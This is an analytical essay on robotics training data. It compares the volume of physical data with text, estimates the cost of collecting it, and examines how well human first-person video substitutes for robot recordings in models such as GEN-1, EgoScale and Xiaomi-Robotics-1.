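| 20 megabytes a second (earlier version) | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹³ | 58 |
| 1 megabyte a second (later version) | 5.8 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ | 0.6 |
| 1 megabit a second (low estimate) | 7.2 × 10¹² | 10¹⁴ | 0.07 |

The ratio changes by a factor of about 800 between the top and bottom rows, so it can't show that vision supplies more data than text. LeCun's weaker point still holds in the later version. A child takes in a comparable amount of data in four years, while a person would need 400,000 years to read the text. He concludes that AI is "never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text".

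That doesn't follow from the byte count. A reply in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that the comparison should include blind and deafblind people, who grow up intelligent with little or no visual input. This suggests that much depends on the learner. The reply also points out that leading models now train on images, which LeCun leaves out of their total.

Children's use of language supports the same conclusion. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would hear about 105 million in four years. Even this estimate, which the author calls ludicrously high, is about 100,000 times smaller than the 15 trillion tokens a typical language model is trained on. Sight may make up some of the difference for most children, but blind children also learn to talk, so the rest probably comes from the brain.

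LeCun and Levine also disagree about repetition. Levine thinks that robot recordings carry little information for their size because each moment is so similar to the last. According to Le's summary, LeCun considers video's redundancy an advantage, because a model can learn by prediction only if some parts of the data can be predicted from others. Both are right to a degree, but neither has measured how much useful information an hour of video contains.

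Their remedies differ too. LeCun wants models to predict a summary of a scene that leaves out unpredictable details. He compares this to the gas law PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without tracking individual molecules. In his design, called JEPA, one network learns to summarise the scene while another learns to predict the next summary. This can fail if the first network learns to give every scene the same summary, which makes prediction perfect but useless. LeCun says AMI's models can already tell when something impossible happens on screen.

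Levine thinks a purpose would help a learner pick out the relevant data. Someone who watched recordings of many sports for a year before learning that she had to play tennis would have wasted much of her time. If she had known from the start, she would have watched the right things. Likewise, a robot with a job has a reason to attend to the cup and ignore the clouds. If either remedy works, text's advantage is temporary. According to MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, Vincent Sitzmann, who builds models that predict how scenes change, expects robotics to have a breakthrough like the one language models had.

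### What people never wrote down

If text is valuable because it holds people's thinking, it is less useful for things people do without thinking. Recipe writers tell the cook to fold in the egg whites gently, but not how far to tilt the spatula or how hard to push, and most of them couldn't explain it if asked.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and gave cycling as an example. A rider who starts to tip steers into the fall. For a given lean, the sharpness of the curve is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and knowing it wouldn't keep a beginner upright. A language model can learn the rule from books, but a robot would need the skill itself to ride a bicycle.

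Levine connects this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as picking things up, have been hard for AI, while chess and calculus have been easier. He says a well-practised movement needs little conscious thought or memory, and gives the example of an Olympic swimmer whose stroke has become automatic. Patel had watched one of Levine's robots turn a pair of shorts the right way out and fold them, although its model had access to only about the last second of what had happened.

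But a model can learn a tacit skill from examples. Most English speakers can't state the rule that makes them write "a big red bus" and not "a red big bus", yet language models learned it, because a finished sentence contains every choice of word and order that the writer made. Robotics needs recordings of a skill much more than explanations of it, because a folded shirt doesn't show the movements that folded it.

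Robots can use what models learn from text for the part of a job that people can put into words. Levine's company built its π0 model on Gemma, a language model that Google released openly, and added an image encoder and a module that outputs movements. While working on the next version, π0.5, the company's researchers found that once a robot was competent enough, they could improve it by telling it what to do next, such as to put the cup in the sink, without steering every movement. They had still needed recorded movements to get the robot to that point.

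Recorded movements may also combine in new ways. Levine points out that a language model can write a recipe in the phonetic alphabet, which people use almost entirely to show how single words are pronounced. His laundry robot once picked up two T-shirts by accident, put the second back in the bin and went on folding the first. It did the same when his team dropped extra items on the table, and it stood up a shopping bag that had fallen over. Nobody had set out to collect data for these behaviours. But Levine said somebody had probably picked up a fallen bag during the recordings, so it isn't clear how much of the behaviour was new.

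## The view that physical data can be bought or made

Robotics companies can't download their training data, but they can pay people to produce it. Since 2025 they have paid for far more than DROID's 350 hours. Optimists about physical data expect this spending to close the gap with text, and they think the gap is much smaller than Goldberg's 100,000 years.

### How quickly the hours add up

In November 2025 Generalist AI had 270,000 hours of recordings of manual work from homes, warehouses and other workplaces, and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. Goldberg's 100,000 data-years are about 877 million hours. At 10,000 hours a week, Generalist would need about 1,700 years to record that much.

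That assumes the company never expands. Suppose instead that it records 500,000 hours in the first year and doubles its output every year. Its total after n years is then:

500,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

This reaches 877 million when 2ⁿ is about 1,754, so n is about 10.8. The company would finish in the eleventh year, when it would record about as much as in the previous ten years combined. Starting with ten times as many hours would save only about three years, so how long it takes depends mostly on whether the doubling continues.

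Generalist's own figures don't show doubling yet. GeekPark's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, a Chinese report on the company, puts its total at more than half a million hours by April 2026. That is at least 230,000 more hours in about five months, or a little over 10,000 a week, roughly the same rate as the previous November.

The industry as a whole is growing faster, mainly by filming people. Micro1, a Californian data company, receives more than 160,000 hours of video a month from about 4,000 people in 71 countries (Yang, 2026, *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*). In August 2026, Dyna Robotics announced a model trained on over a million hours of first-person video (Dyna Robotics, 2026). One American customer wants the video-analysis company TwelveLabs to process at least 7.3 million hours a year, according to the Korean news report *피지컬 AI 학습비 낮출 '1인칭 영상' 가공 경쟁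 본격화* (조, 2026). If video of people counted in full, reaching 877 million hours would take 120 years at that rate, or seven years if the rate doubled annually.

Companies' targets are less reliable than their totals. The start-up Build AI wants more than a billion hours of data by 2028, according to Chen's *Take Ten-Thousand*, an essay on China's robot-data industry. That is about 114,000 data-years, more than Goldberg's entire gap. But Build AI has raised only a little over $30 million, or about three cents for each hour it wants.

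Doubling also requires a very large workforce. A Beijing researcher told Chen that Generalist had used 1,000 workers to collect over 250,000 hours in six months, or about ten hours a week each. Micro1's contributors average about the same. At that rate, about 500 hours per person per year, the eleventh year of doubling would need about a million people. The Chinese retailer JD.com has signed up more than 100,000 residents of one city, Suqian, to film themselves working, so a million is conceivable.

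Market researchers expect much slower growth. Yang reports forecasts that the data collection and labelling industry will grow by about 30 percent a year, to at least $10 billion by 2030. At that rate, it would take 24 years to get from the same 500,000 hours to 877 million. But these forecasts are for revenue, and hours can grow faster than revenue if prices fall.

### What an hour costs

Goldberg argued that eight hours of data require eight hours of paid work. Some data companies avoid paying for most of that work by filming people in their existing jobs. MyRobin, an outsourcing company in Jakarta, gives such workers cameras. A worker who records five or six hours a day can earn up to 3.3 million rupiah a month, or 50 to 60 percent of the city's minimum wage, on top of a salary, according to The Business Times' *Why the robot data gold rush is on borrowed time*. Like web text, the recording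 is a by-product of work that somebody wanted done anyway, but the worker still wants payment for it.

Competition has made raw footage cheap. The head of Humyn Labs, a data company in Bengaluru, told The Business Times that the price had fallen within a year from $6–10 an hour to $2–3. But before a robotics company can train on the footage, workers have to trim it, remove faces and other personal details, and label it. The labels may cover the pose of the hands, the location of objects, the moment of contact and the boundaries between actions such as "pick screw" and "align panel", according to The Indian Express' *Why workers that are helping teach AI robots their trade are worried*.

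An unnamed industry expert told Chen that in China an hour of raw first-person footage costs about 100 yuan, and an hour of usable data 500 to 700 yuan. It isn't clear whether the second price includes the first. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, a newsletter article, puts the going rate in China for an hour of recordings from actual robots at 500 to 1,000 yuan. The table applies these prices to the 10 million hours that Goldman Sachs has suggested and to Goldberg's 877 million, assuming a round 7 yuan to the dollar.

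| Type of data | Price per hour | 10 million hours | 877 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw first-person video, India and South-East Asia | $2–3 | $20–30 million | $1.8–2.6 billion |
| Raw first-person video, China | $14 | $140 million | $12.5 billion |
| Prepared first-person video, China | $71–100 | $0.7–1 billion | $63–88 billion |
| Robot recordings, China | $71–143 | $0.7–1.4 billion | $63–125 billion |

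Ten million prepared hours would cost 5 to 7 billion yuan, which is affordable compared with the 50 billion yuan that Chen says had been invested in Chinese robot-intelligence start-ups by September 2025. The larger total would cost about ten times that investment, and five to seven times Lichtenberg's figure for investment in humanoid robots in 2026. No start-up could pay that much, but the largest technology companies each spend more in a year, mostly on data centres.

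The table also suggests that preparing video removes much of its price advantage over robot recordings. But the prices of robot recordings may be artificially low. According to *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, figures from the robot maker AgiBot imply that labour alone costs 265 to 2,244 yuan per hour of trajectories, while collectors earn 21 to 26 yuan an hour. If collectors' wages were the only labour cost, each recorded hour would take at least ten hours of work, so Goldberg's one-for-one rate may be too optimistic. Outside these Chinese data factories, teleoperation often costs hundreds of dollars an hour, according to Gasgoo's *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots*.

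Chen's expert doubts that collection can get any cheaper, but preparation makes up most of the cost of usable video, and software can do some of it. The Chinese company Xiaomi used an AI model to describe about 100,000 hours of recordings in roughly two weeks, according to The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models*. This was easier than describing video of bare hands, because Xiaomi's collectors held grippers that recorded the movements directly.

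### What a robot can take from a language model

Goldberg compares the robot's data with all the text and images used to train a leading model. A robot may not need that much data of its own, because its developers can start with a model already trained on text and images.

Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces this to 2022, when Google researchers used a language model to plan a robot's work. The model could work out that to clean up a spill, the robot should find a rag and go to the spill, and it had enough general knowledge to reject a placemat as a substitute. But it couldn't move the robot's arm, which needed separate software.

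The following year, Google's researchers further trained a vision-language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The model learned to take an instruction and a camera image and output the position and rotation of the robot's gripper as a sequence of numbers. They called the result a vision-language-action model. The original model could already recognize a banana, so the demonstrations only had to teach it how to pick one up.

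Physical Intelligence's π0 works in a similar way. Levine told Patel that it needs a separate movement module because movements are continuous and must come quickly, so they don't fit the format of text tokens. If someone asks the robot to clean the kitchen, the model can break the job into steps in words, such as picking up a dish and then a sponge, and pass each step to the movement module. Levine also thinks general knowledge lets a robot avoid some mistakes without making them first. For example, a language model can guess what will happen to someone who walks across a floor marked as slippery.

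For this reason, Levine compares his company's recordings with the datasets used to train models on images and text together. In September 2025 he put the gap at 10 to 100 times. That is still large, but at least a thousand times smaller than Goldberg's original ratio of 100,000 to one. Levine was recalling an earlier count and didn't explain how his team had made it.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is newer evidence that general training helps with physical tasks. It was briefly the top-rated model on RoboDojo, a test of robot control, ahead of specialised models including Physical Intelligence's π0.5. It chose exact gripper positions itself, without handing the movements to another model. But it paused for seconds at a time before moving, which is too slow for most robot work, and it is far too large to run on board a robot. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale,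 told Williams that Astra was "not very useful" for now. Still, the result suggests that a general model can acquire much of the knowledge needed for simple manipulation. Nobody can say how much of that knowledge came from text without knowing everything Astra trained on.

### How much would be enough

Estimates of the data robots need range from millions of hours to billions, and Goldman Sachs's is near the low end. According to ANI's *AI robotics may need 10 million hours of interaction data*, the bank estimated in October 2026 that general-purpose robots would need about 10 million hours to reach production-level capability. Ten million hours is about 1,140 data-years, or about 1/88 of Goldberg's figure.

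The bank's estimate came from a 28 October call with one robotics algorithm engineer, whom ANI doesn't name, and ANI gives no calculation behind it. It refers to high-quality recordings that combine several senses. The bank noted that first-person video lacks information about force and contact. Dyna Robotics and JD.com are also aiming for 10 million hours, but of video, so reaching their targets wouldn't meet the estimate. The bank also named obstacles that more recordings might not remove, such as models that react too slowly to sudden movements.

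At the other extreme, Arian Sadeghi, who runs robotics data at Micro1, which sells such data, told Yang that robots would probably need "billions of hours" of it for household chores alone.

Generalist says it can calculate how much pretraining data it would take to bring the error on a given task down to a chosen level, using a scaling law fitted to its own results. But that error measures how closely the model predicts a person's next movement. A laundry needs to know how often the robot will drop or tear a shirt, and nobody has published a reliable way to work that out from the prediction error.

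It is practical to ask, as Levine prefers to, how much data a robot needs to start work. He told Patel that the more narrowly a company defines the first job, the sooner its robot can begin working and recording data that improves it. The amount needed depends on the job, and is already known to be small for some, such as Ambi Robotics' package sorting. Starting is harder for a home robot. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, describes a "chicken-and-egg problem" in Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*. Robots need to be useful before they can collect data at work, and they probably need a good deal of data to become useful.

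### More hours of the same thing

Patel asked Levine why, if data was the bottleneck, his company didn't hire 100 times as many operators immediately. Levine replied that more of the same data would teach the robot more tasks, but wouldn't necessarily make it faster, more reliable or better at handling unusual situations. His team was still working out which data would improve those abilities. Levine is an optimist, so his uncertainty about which data to buy is a serious problem for the argument that money can solve the data shortage.

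Buyers of video face the same problem of repetition. Michael Cho, whose company Frodobots makes cameras for recording first-person video, told The Business Times that a model may learn little more from assembly-line footage after a few days. Factories are the cheapest places to film many workers, but they try to keep work predictable, so their footage is among the least informative. This supports Billard's objection to relying on scaling alone.

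Much of the footage is also poor. The founder of the data company Objectways told Yang that only about half of what his contractors submit is usable. Albert Causo of Hand Plus Robotics, a Singaporean company, estimates that five minutes or less of each hour is usable, because video mostly shows where an object is and how to approach it. By that estimate, Micro1's 160,000 hours a month would yield at most about 13,000 usable hours. The two men probably mean different things by "usable", since Objectways checks whether a recording meets its standards and Causo is estimating how much of it would help a robot.

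Generalist trained models on eight data collections from three suppliers and concluded that quality and variety matter more than volume. In one case, a mixture of two collections from the same supplier gave a higher prediction error than either collection alone, although the mixture did better on a second measure. The differences in error were only a few percent, so they are weak evidence about how useful the robots would be. Generalist's recordings come from thousands of places and cover work from peeling potatoes to threading bolts, so Billard's objection applies less to its totals than it would to hours recorded in a few factories.

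### Data that only one company can use

Every language-model developer could get the same copy of the web from Common Crawl, but robot data is mostly private. One company, Generalist, holds about 140 times as many hours of recorded manual work as the largest open robot dataset.

Buyers often make the data hard to share. They may specify the lighting, background and exact movements, and exclusive contracts may prevent the seller from offering the recordings to anyone else, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026), which summarises Chen's findings. Each robotics company therefore has to pay for its own collection. If ten companies each wanted 10 million prepared hours from China, they would spend $7–10 billion in total, but each would own only 10 million hours.

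The Business Times reports that buyers have become wary of vendors who ignore exclusivity and resell the same recordings. Adding up the hours that different companies claim may therefore count some footage twice. Falling prices are another risk for sellers. The head of Humyn Labs expects companies that sell only raw footage to become "a useless commodity" within nine to 12 months. Cheap footage benefits buyers, but suppliers may leave the business or switch to richer recordings that cost more.

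Governments could pay for a shared stock of robot data. Chen reports that China had 40 state-owned centres for collecting such data by the end of 2025, though they need not publish what they record. Companies can also share a trained model without sharing its data. Nvidia has released robot models that other laboratories can use for free. Keechin Goh, who runs a computer-vision start-up in Singapore, told The Business Times that companies still need to collect their own recordings despite these releases.

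### Doing without the language model

Generalist (2026) trained about 99 percent of the parameters of its GEN-1 model from scratch, on more than half a million hours of its own recordings. The company rejects the idea that robots should start with knowledge from text, and calls training on images and language a "crutch" that helped while robotics was short of data.

This weakens the argument that language models reduce the amount of physical data robots need. If the best robot models gain little from text, companies will have to record data they had hoped language models would make unnecessary. However, Generalist claims only that half a million hours of recordings were enough to replace the help from text, not that text never helped. That is about 57 data-years, or roughly 1/1,750 of Goldberg's gap. At Chen's prices for prepared video, it would cost $36–50 million, a small fraction of the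 more than $500 million that GeekPark says Generalist has raised.

The claim needs independent support. Generalist's post includes no test of GEN-1 against a model that started from language and trained on the same recordings, and it doesn't explain what the remaining 1 percent of the parameters do. The company's reputation and value also depend heavily on its data. GeekPark notes that Generalist hasn't disclosed how much of its next model, GEN-1.5, it trained from scratch.

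GEN-1.5 can attempt a new task after seeing it once. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59 percent across ten tasks, rising to 83 percent after a little training on five minutes of data per task. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, was cautiously optimistic but pointed out that success after one demonstration depends on how close the new task is to the pretraining data. If the model had already seen many similar jars and zips, unscrewing a lid after one demonstration doesn't show that it could learn unfamiliar work as quickly.

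## Can recordings of people replace recordings of robots?

Most of the hours of data that companies are buying show people working without robots. How far these recordings close Goldberg's gap depends on how useful an hour of human movement is for training a robot. By Jang's count, companies already have hundreds of data-years if that hour is as useful as an hour of teleoperation, but less than one if it is a thousandth as useful.

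*Do as I Do* (2026), a paper on getting robot training data from everyday video, distinguishes between watching a task and doing it. Children who watch an adult can soon do the task themselves, but robots mostly can't and still learn from recordings of robots moving.

### What the recordings leave out

With first-person video, software has to estimate afterwards where the camera and hands were in each frame. These estimates are rough because held objects often hide the fingers. Apple's *EgoDex* has 829 hours of video with more accurate estimates, recorded with a headset that tracks every finger joint using several cameras. Another collection, EgoVerse, has 1,362 hours covering 1,965 tasks, according to *Not All Actions Are Equal* (2026).

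The alternative is to have people collect data with a hand-held gripper like the one on many robot arms. The common design is called the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI). It records its own path and how far its jaws are open, which is close to the commands a robot needs. But the recordings leave out anything a human hand can do that two stiff jaws can't.

| | First-person video | Hand-held gripper | Teleoperated robot |
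|---|---|---|---|
| Path of the hand | Estimated from images | Recorded by the device | Recorded at the joints |
| Fingers | Estimated for the whole hand | Only how far the jaws are open | Whatever the robot's hand can do |
| Joints of the robot's arm | Missing | Missing | Recorded |
| Force and touch | Missing unless the person wears sensors | Missing unless the gripper has sensors | Often missing, otherwise crude |
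| Speed | Natural | Close to natural | Slow |

A video of a person unscrewing a jar shows her hand around the lid, but her hand looks much the same whether she squeezes gently or as hard as she can. If she uses a handheld gripper, the recording shows her wrist turning, but her elbow may have moved to a position the robot's elbow can't reach. Teleoperation avoids that problem because the robot itself makes the movement, but the operator works slowly and often can't feel the lid.

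### GEN-0

Generalist AI pretrained its GEN-0 model on the 270,000 hours it had recorded by November 2025. To test the effect of more data, the company pretrained copies of the model on different-sized portions of the recordings, then post-trained each copy on the same 16 sets of tasks, ranging from building with Lego to packing fast food. On all 16, the copies pretrained on more data made smaller errors in predicting the next movement.

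The errors followed the same kind of curve that Kaplan and colleagues had fitted to text, with recorded movements in place of tokens. The company used the curve for clothes handling, which includes sorting, buttoning and hanging, to predict the error after a billion recorded movements.

Model size mattered too. A model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving with more data, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Researchers call this stalling ossification and had seen it before in language models, but in ones with only about 10 million parameters. Generalist AI links the difference to Moravec's paradox and suggests that physical skill needs a bigger model before scaling helps. This could also explain why earlier robotics research, which used smaller models and far less data, found no such trend.

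The company then tested robots without telling evaluators which model they were watching. After post-training on only 5.6 hours of recordings of the tasks, models with more pretraining succeeded more often. Pretraining reduced the need for such recordings but didn't remove it, since the best success rates, up to 99 percent, came from combining full pretraining with more than 550 hours of task recordings.

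### GEN-1

Generalist's next model, from April 2026, had half a million hours of pretraining data. Generalist says that none of it came from robots. People wore cheap recording devices while they did millions of different activities, and the model met a robot for the first time in post-training, with about one hour of robot data for each task. (In November the company had described a data operation that used both devices and robots. The robot recordings may have gone only into post-training.)

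Generalist published success rates on three tasks for GEN-1, for GEN-0, and for a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining at all:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19 to 64 percent is the better evidence for human recordings, because the main difference between those two models is the pretraining. The rise from 64 to 99 percent has several causes. For GEN-1, which Generalist prefers to call a system, the company added data and compute, let the robots learn from their own attempts by reinforcement learning, had people guide them, and changed how the model runs.

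GEN-1 was also faster, folding a box in about 12 seconds, while GEN-0 and Physical Intelligence's π0 each took 34 seconds to fold an identical one. Generalist credits this partly to its recordings, because people wearing the devices work at a natural speed, unlike teleoperators.

Generalist also filmed long runs without human help, including 200 boxes and 1,800 packs of blocks. A robot that succeeds 99 percent of the time would get through 200 boxes in a row only about one time in seven (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). So either the robot does better than 99 percent, it sometimes recovers from its own failures, or the company filmed one of its better runs. A run of 1,800 would almost never happen at 99 percent, so packing blocks is probably easier.

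Generalist says that some of the tasks it tried did not reach 99 percent, and that some jobs need better reliability or more speed than GEN-1 offers. It also warns about improvisation, such as shaking a bag to settle an object inside it. Improvising helps when something goes wrong, but a customer may not want a robot that invents its own methods.

The company ran all of these tests itself, on tasks it chose, and it is selling access to the model. Early customers have had GEN-1 since April, so they can check the figures on their own work. Results from other laboratories that trained models on recordings of people can support the method, but not these success rates.

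### EgoScale

The clearest published account of what first-person video can do comes from a team at Nvidia, the University of California, Berkeley and the University of Maryland. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, used 20,854 hours of it, covering 9,869 scenes and 6,015 tasks in places such as homes, flower shops and repair shops. They trained in three stages:

1. In pretraining, the model watched the video and learned to predict how the person's wrists and fingers would move next.
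2. In a short middle stage, it trained on people and robots doing the same 344 tabletop tasks with matching cameras. This took about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings.
3. In post-training, it learned each test task from teleoperated demonstrations on the robot, usually 100 of them.

The first stage required translating human hand movements into robot ones. Software marked 21 points on each human hand, and a program calculated the joint angles that would bring a robot hand with 22 movable joints closest to the same pose. For the arm, the team kept only how the wrist had moved since the start of each short segment, so it didn't matter where the camera was or whose arm it was. Robot data also includes the robot's joint positions, which videos of people lack, so the team filled that input with a placeholder.

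Zheng and colleagues tested whether more video helped by pretraining on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, without the middle stage. The average score on five tasks, including drawing liquid into a syringe and sliding one card off a tight deck, rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The score gives partial credit, such as 0.1 for picking up the syringe, even if the robot then spills everything. Each doubling of the data added about 0.09. At that rate, three more doublings, to about 160,000 hours, would bring a perfect score, but the last failures are likely to be the hardest to remove.

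The team also fitted a formula to the error in predicting hand movements in video the model hadn't seen:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

They define D as hours of video, but the formula then gives a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for an average of squares. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours, which gives an error of 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000. The fit is then almost perfect over the range the team tested (R² = 0.998), though it rests on only five points.

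Even on that reading, the line reaches zero error at about 3 million hours, or somewhere between roughly 1 million and 18 million given the rounding of the coefficients. Real errors can't reach zero, because people rarely do a job exactly the same way twice, so the line has to flatten before then. Dyna Robotics already trains on more than a million hours of video. Zheng and colleagues decline to extrapolate their robot results beyond the range they measured.

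The most useful finding may be that the prediction error tracked the robots' scores across the five models. This suggests that a developer can use the error, which is cheap to measure on human video, to guess which model will work better on a robot, though not how often the robot will fail.

The middle stage mattered most when robot recordings were very scarce. For two new tasks, Zheng and colleagues gave the model a single robot demonstration and 100 matched demonstrations by people for each object. After both earlier stages of training, the model succeeded 88 percent of the time at folding a shirt and 55 percent at unscrewing water bottles. When the team left out either stage, the model failed. Four hours of matched robot recordings made 20,000 hours of video usable for learning from one example. The team concludes that human recordings make robot data more useful but don't replace it.

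### Xiaomi-Robotics-1

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes the model that Xiaomi pretrained on its 100,000 hours of gripper recordings. Xiaomi then post-trained the model on about 10,000 hours of data, of which more than 7,200 came from the company's own robots in homes. Generalist and Nvidia used far less robot data.

On RoboCasa365, a set of household tasks in a simulated kitchen, Xiaomi's model succeeded 57.6 percent of the time, against 46.6 percent for the best earlier model. (One version of the abstract gives 57.4.) That is a clear improvement, but simulation is a poor test of grip and friction, and the score reflects training on robot data as well as gripper data. On four real tasks, including refilling a printer and loading laundry, the *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* summary reports 75 percent success with fewer than 10 hours of demonstrations per task. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 reached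 40 percent with the same data. With up to 40 hours per task, Xiaomi's model reached 85 percent.

Xiaomi tested scaling on a smaller set of about 20,000 hours. When a model trained on an eighth or a quarter of the set, its error fell and then rose as training went on, a sign that it was memorising the recordings. With half or all of the set, the error kept falling. Changing the model's size between 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters made less difference than changing the amount of data, and Xiaomi concluded that data was the main bottleneck.

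That seems to contradict Generalist AI's claim that data no longer limits robotics. Both may be right about their own situations, since Xiaomi tested with less than a tenth as much data as GEN-0 had. Xiaomi's smallest model was also more than twice the size of the Generalist model that stalled, so it may already have been large enough.

| Model | Recordings of people | Robot data shared across tasks | Robot data for each task |
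|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1 | Over 500,000 hours | None reported | About 1 hour |
| EgoScale | About 20,900 hours, plus 50 matched hours | 4 hours | Usually 100 demonstrations |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Over 100,000 hours | Over 7,200 hours, plus public datasets | Under 10 hours on average |

The three developers wanted different things from their robot data. Xiaomi wanted a robot that could follow spoken-style instructions in a home it had never seen, without training for the specific job. Generalist trains GEN-1 separately for each job. So the table doesn't show that Xiaomi wasted its 7,200 hours, and a general household robot may need many more hours than a robot that folds boxes.

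### Levine's sporks

Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence has made the best-known argument against relying on substitute data, such as human video, data from hand-held grippers, and simulation. In his essay *Sporks of AGI*, he compares these substitutes to a spork, a compromise between a spoon and a fork.

In his account, a substitute recording helps only where three things overlap: what the person did, what the robot's body can do, and what the model treats as the same behaviour in both. Someone unscrewing a bottle may roll the cap between finger and thumb. A robot with two jaws has to grip, turn, let go and grip again, so it can learn from the video that the cap should come off, but very little about how to remove it.

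The more original part of the argument is that a stronger model is better at telling hands from grippers, so it can learn separate behaviours for each and carry less from one to the other. The overlap would therefore shrink as models improve, whereas a company with a million hours of video hopes it will grow. Developers can try to hide the difference, for example by covering the hands in the images. But a model that can't see what kind of hand it has is weaker, because the right movement depends on the hand. Levine concludes that substitute data should supplement robot recordings but can't replace them.

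His readers raised good objections. One pointed out that tennis players develop most of their skill through drills, which are substitutes for matches. Another argued that a person is just another kind of body, and closer to a robot with fingers than a gripper is, so video of bare hands may be the better substitute for recordings of humanoid robots. A third noted that a single language model handles many languages that look very different on the surface, and carries ideas from one to another.

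Some of Levine's own work supports them. In *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (Heater, 2026), he describes a project in which 33 laboratories donated recordings from their own, mostly dissimilar robots. A model trained on all the recordings succeeded about 50 percent more often, on average, than the models those laboratories had tuned for their own tasks. Evidently, a model can learn from recordings of different bodies.

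In *Sergey Levine*, Levine described to Peterman an experiment that tested whether that holds for human bodies. His colleague Suraj Nair and a researcher from Georgia Tech took models already trained on robot data, added video of people, and looked at how the models represented the two internally. In models trained on little robot data, human and robot recordings fell into separate groups. In models trained on a great deal of data from many robots, the recordings grouped by task, and a person folding a shirt was represented much like a robot folding one.

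This result seems to conflict with the claim that stronger models will separate people from robots more sharply, since the better-trained model separated them less sharply. Levine concludes from this result that developers should start with robot data and then add human video, much as a pilot can learn from a flight simulator because she already knows what the real world is like.

Generalist and Nvidia reversed the order, training on recordings of people first and robots last, and it worked. GEN-1 is the hardest case for Levine because its hour of robot data per task was only a supplement, and it learned mostly from half a million hours of human recordings. But it may be an easier case than it looks, because Generalist says that it "shipped thousands of robot hands" to new places to record activities. If its collectors were wearing or holding those hands, the recordings already showed the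 robot's own fingers, and Levine's overlap would be large from the start.

EgoScale is a better test in that respect because its videos show ordinary human hands. More video kept helping there too, with no sign of the overlap shrinking. But the models in these studies have at most about 10 billion parameters, which is small compared with language models, and Levine's prediction is about what happens as robot models grow.

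None of these experiments has refuted his weaker claim, that a robot needs some data from its own body. They also didn't measure how many hours of human recordings can replace one hour of robot recordings. That would require pretraining one copy of a model on 20,000 hours of human recordings and another on 20,000 hours of robot recordings, then giving both the same test. At the Chinese prices for robot recordings, the robot data would cost between $1.4 million and $2.9 million, which Xiaomi or Nvidia could easily afford.

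### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the Roomba maker iRobot, thinks the problem is worse than a mismatch between human and robot bodies. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a long critique published in September 2025 (Edwards, 2025, *Pioneering roboticist Rodney Brooks says humanoid robots matching human skills*), he argues that companies such as Figure and Tesla, which planned to train humanoids on video of people, were collecting the wrong data and that more of it wouldn't help.

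Brooks argues that the data behind machine learning's successes in speech, images and text had first been prepared by engineers to suit human senses, although people often describe the networks as learning from raw data. Speech systems, for instance, break sound into the frequency bands that telephone engineers had found people need to understand a voice. This preparation drew on a long history of recording sound, pictures and writing so that people elsewhere could hear, see or read them. Nobody has a comparable way to record a touch, send it to someone else and play it back.

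Skilled hands rely heavily on touch. Brooks describes two films from the laboratory of the Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles for a match, drops it, can't pick it up from the table, and takes about four times as long to light one. Cameras don't record the signals from the hand's roughly 17,000 light-pressure receptors, about 1,000 of which are in each fingertip, or from the muscle sensors that measure how hard a person is pulling or pushing.

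The match experiment is slightly weaker evidence than Brooks wants, because the woman did light the match, using her eyes and the feeling left in the rest of her hand. But she also had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips. A robot trained on video would start with neither that practice nor that feeling.

His claim about prepared data is also weaker now, because the raw-pixel models of Tong and colleagues answered questions about pictures well. But those models still needed pixels, and there are no recordings of touch to prepare.

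Many useful jobs need less touch than Brooks implies, which partly answers his argument. He quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who observes that a robot can fold towels and T-shirts by pinching and pulling, with errors of one to three centimetres, and can see whether it is holding the cloth. Holson also drew up 15 household challenges he thought would be hard for humanoids, including hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out. Levine told Heater that his company tried Holson's tasks in late 2025 and could do almost all of them with its existing model and a little extra data. The company ran this test itself. Its robots learned from robot recordings, so the result is evidence against Brooks's pessimism about dexterity more than against his criticism of video.

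EgoScale bears directly on the criticism of video. Zheng and colleagues list its robot's inputs as a head camera, a palm-facing camera on each wrist, and the robot's joint positions, with no touch sensors. With these inputs, the robot could rub a single card off a deck and use a syringe, at least some of the time. The wrist cameras probably partly substituted for touch, since they show at close range whether an object is slipping.

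The robot's failures, however, are what Brooks would expect, because they all happened at the moment of contact, when video shows the least. When the team trained the model on wrist movements alone, without the fingers, the robot gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. When the model predicted fingertip positions instead, small errors made the robot lose contact with cards and bottle caps. Even the best version sometimes lost its hold on a bottle after the cap came off.

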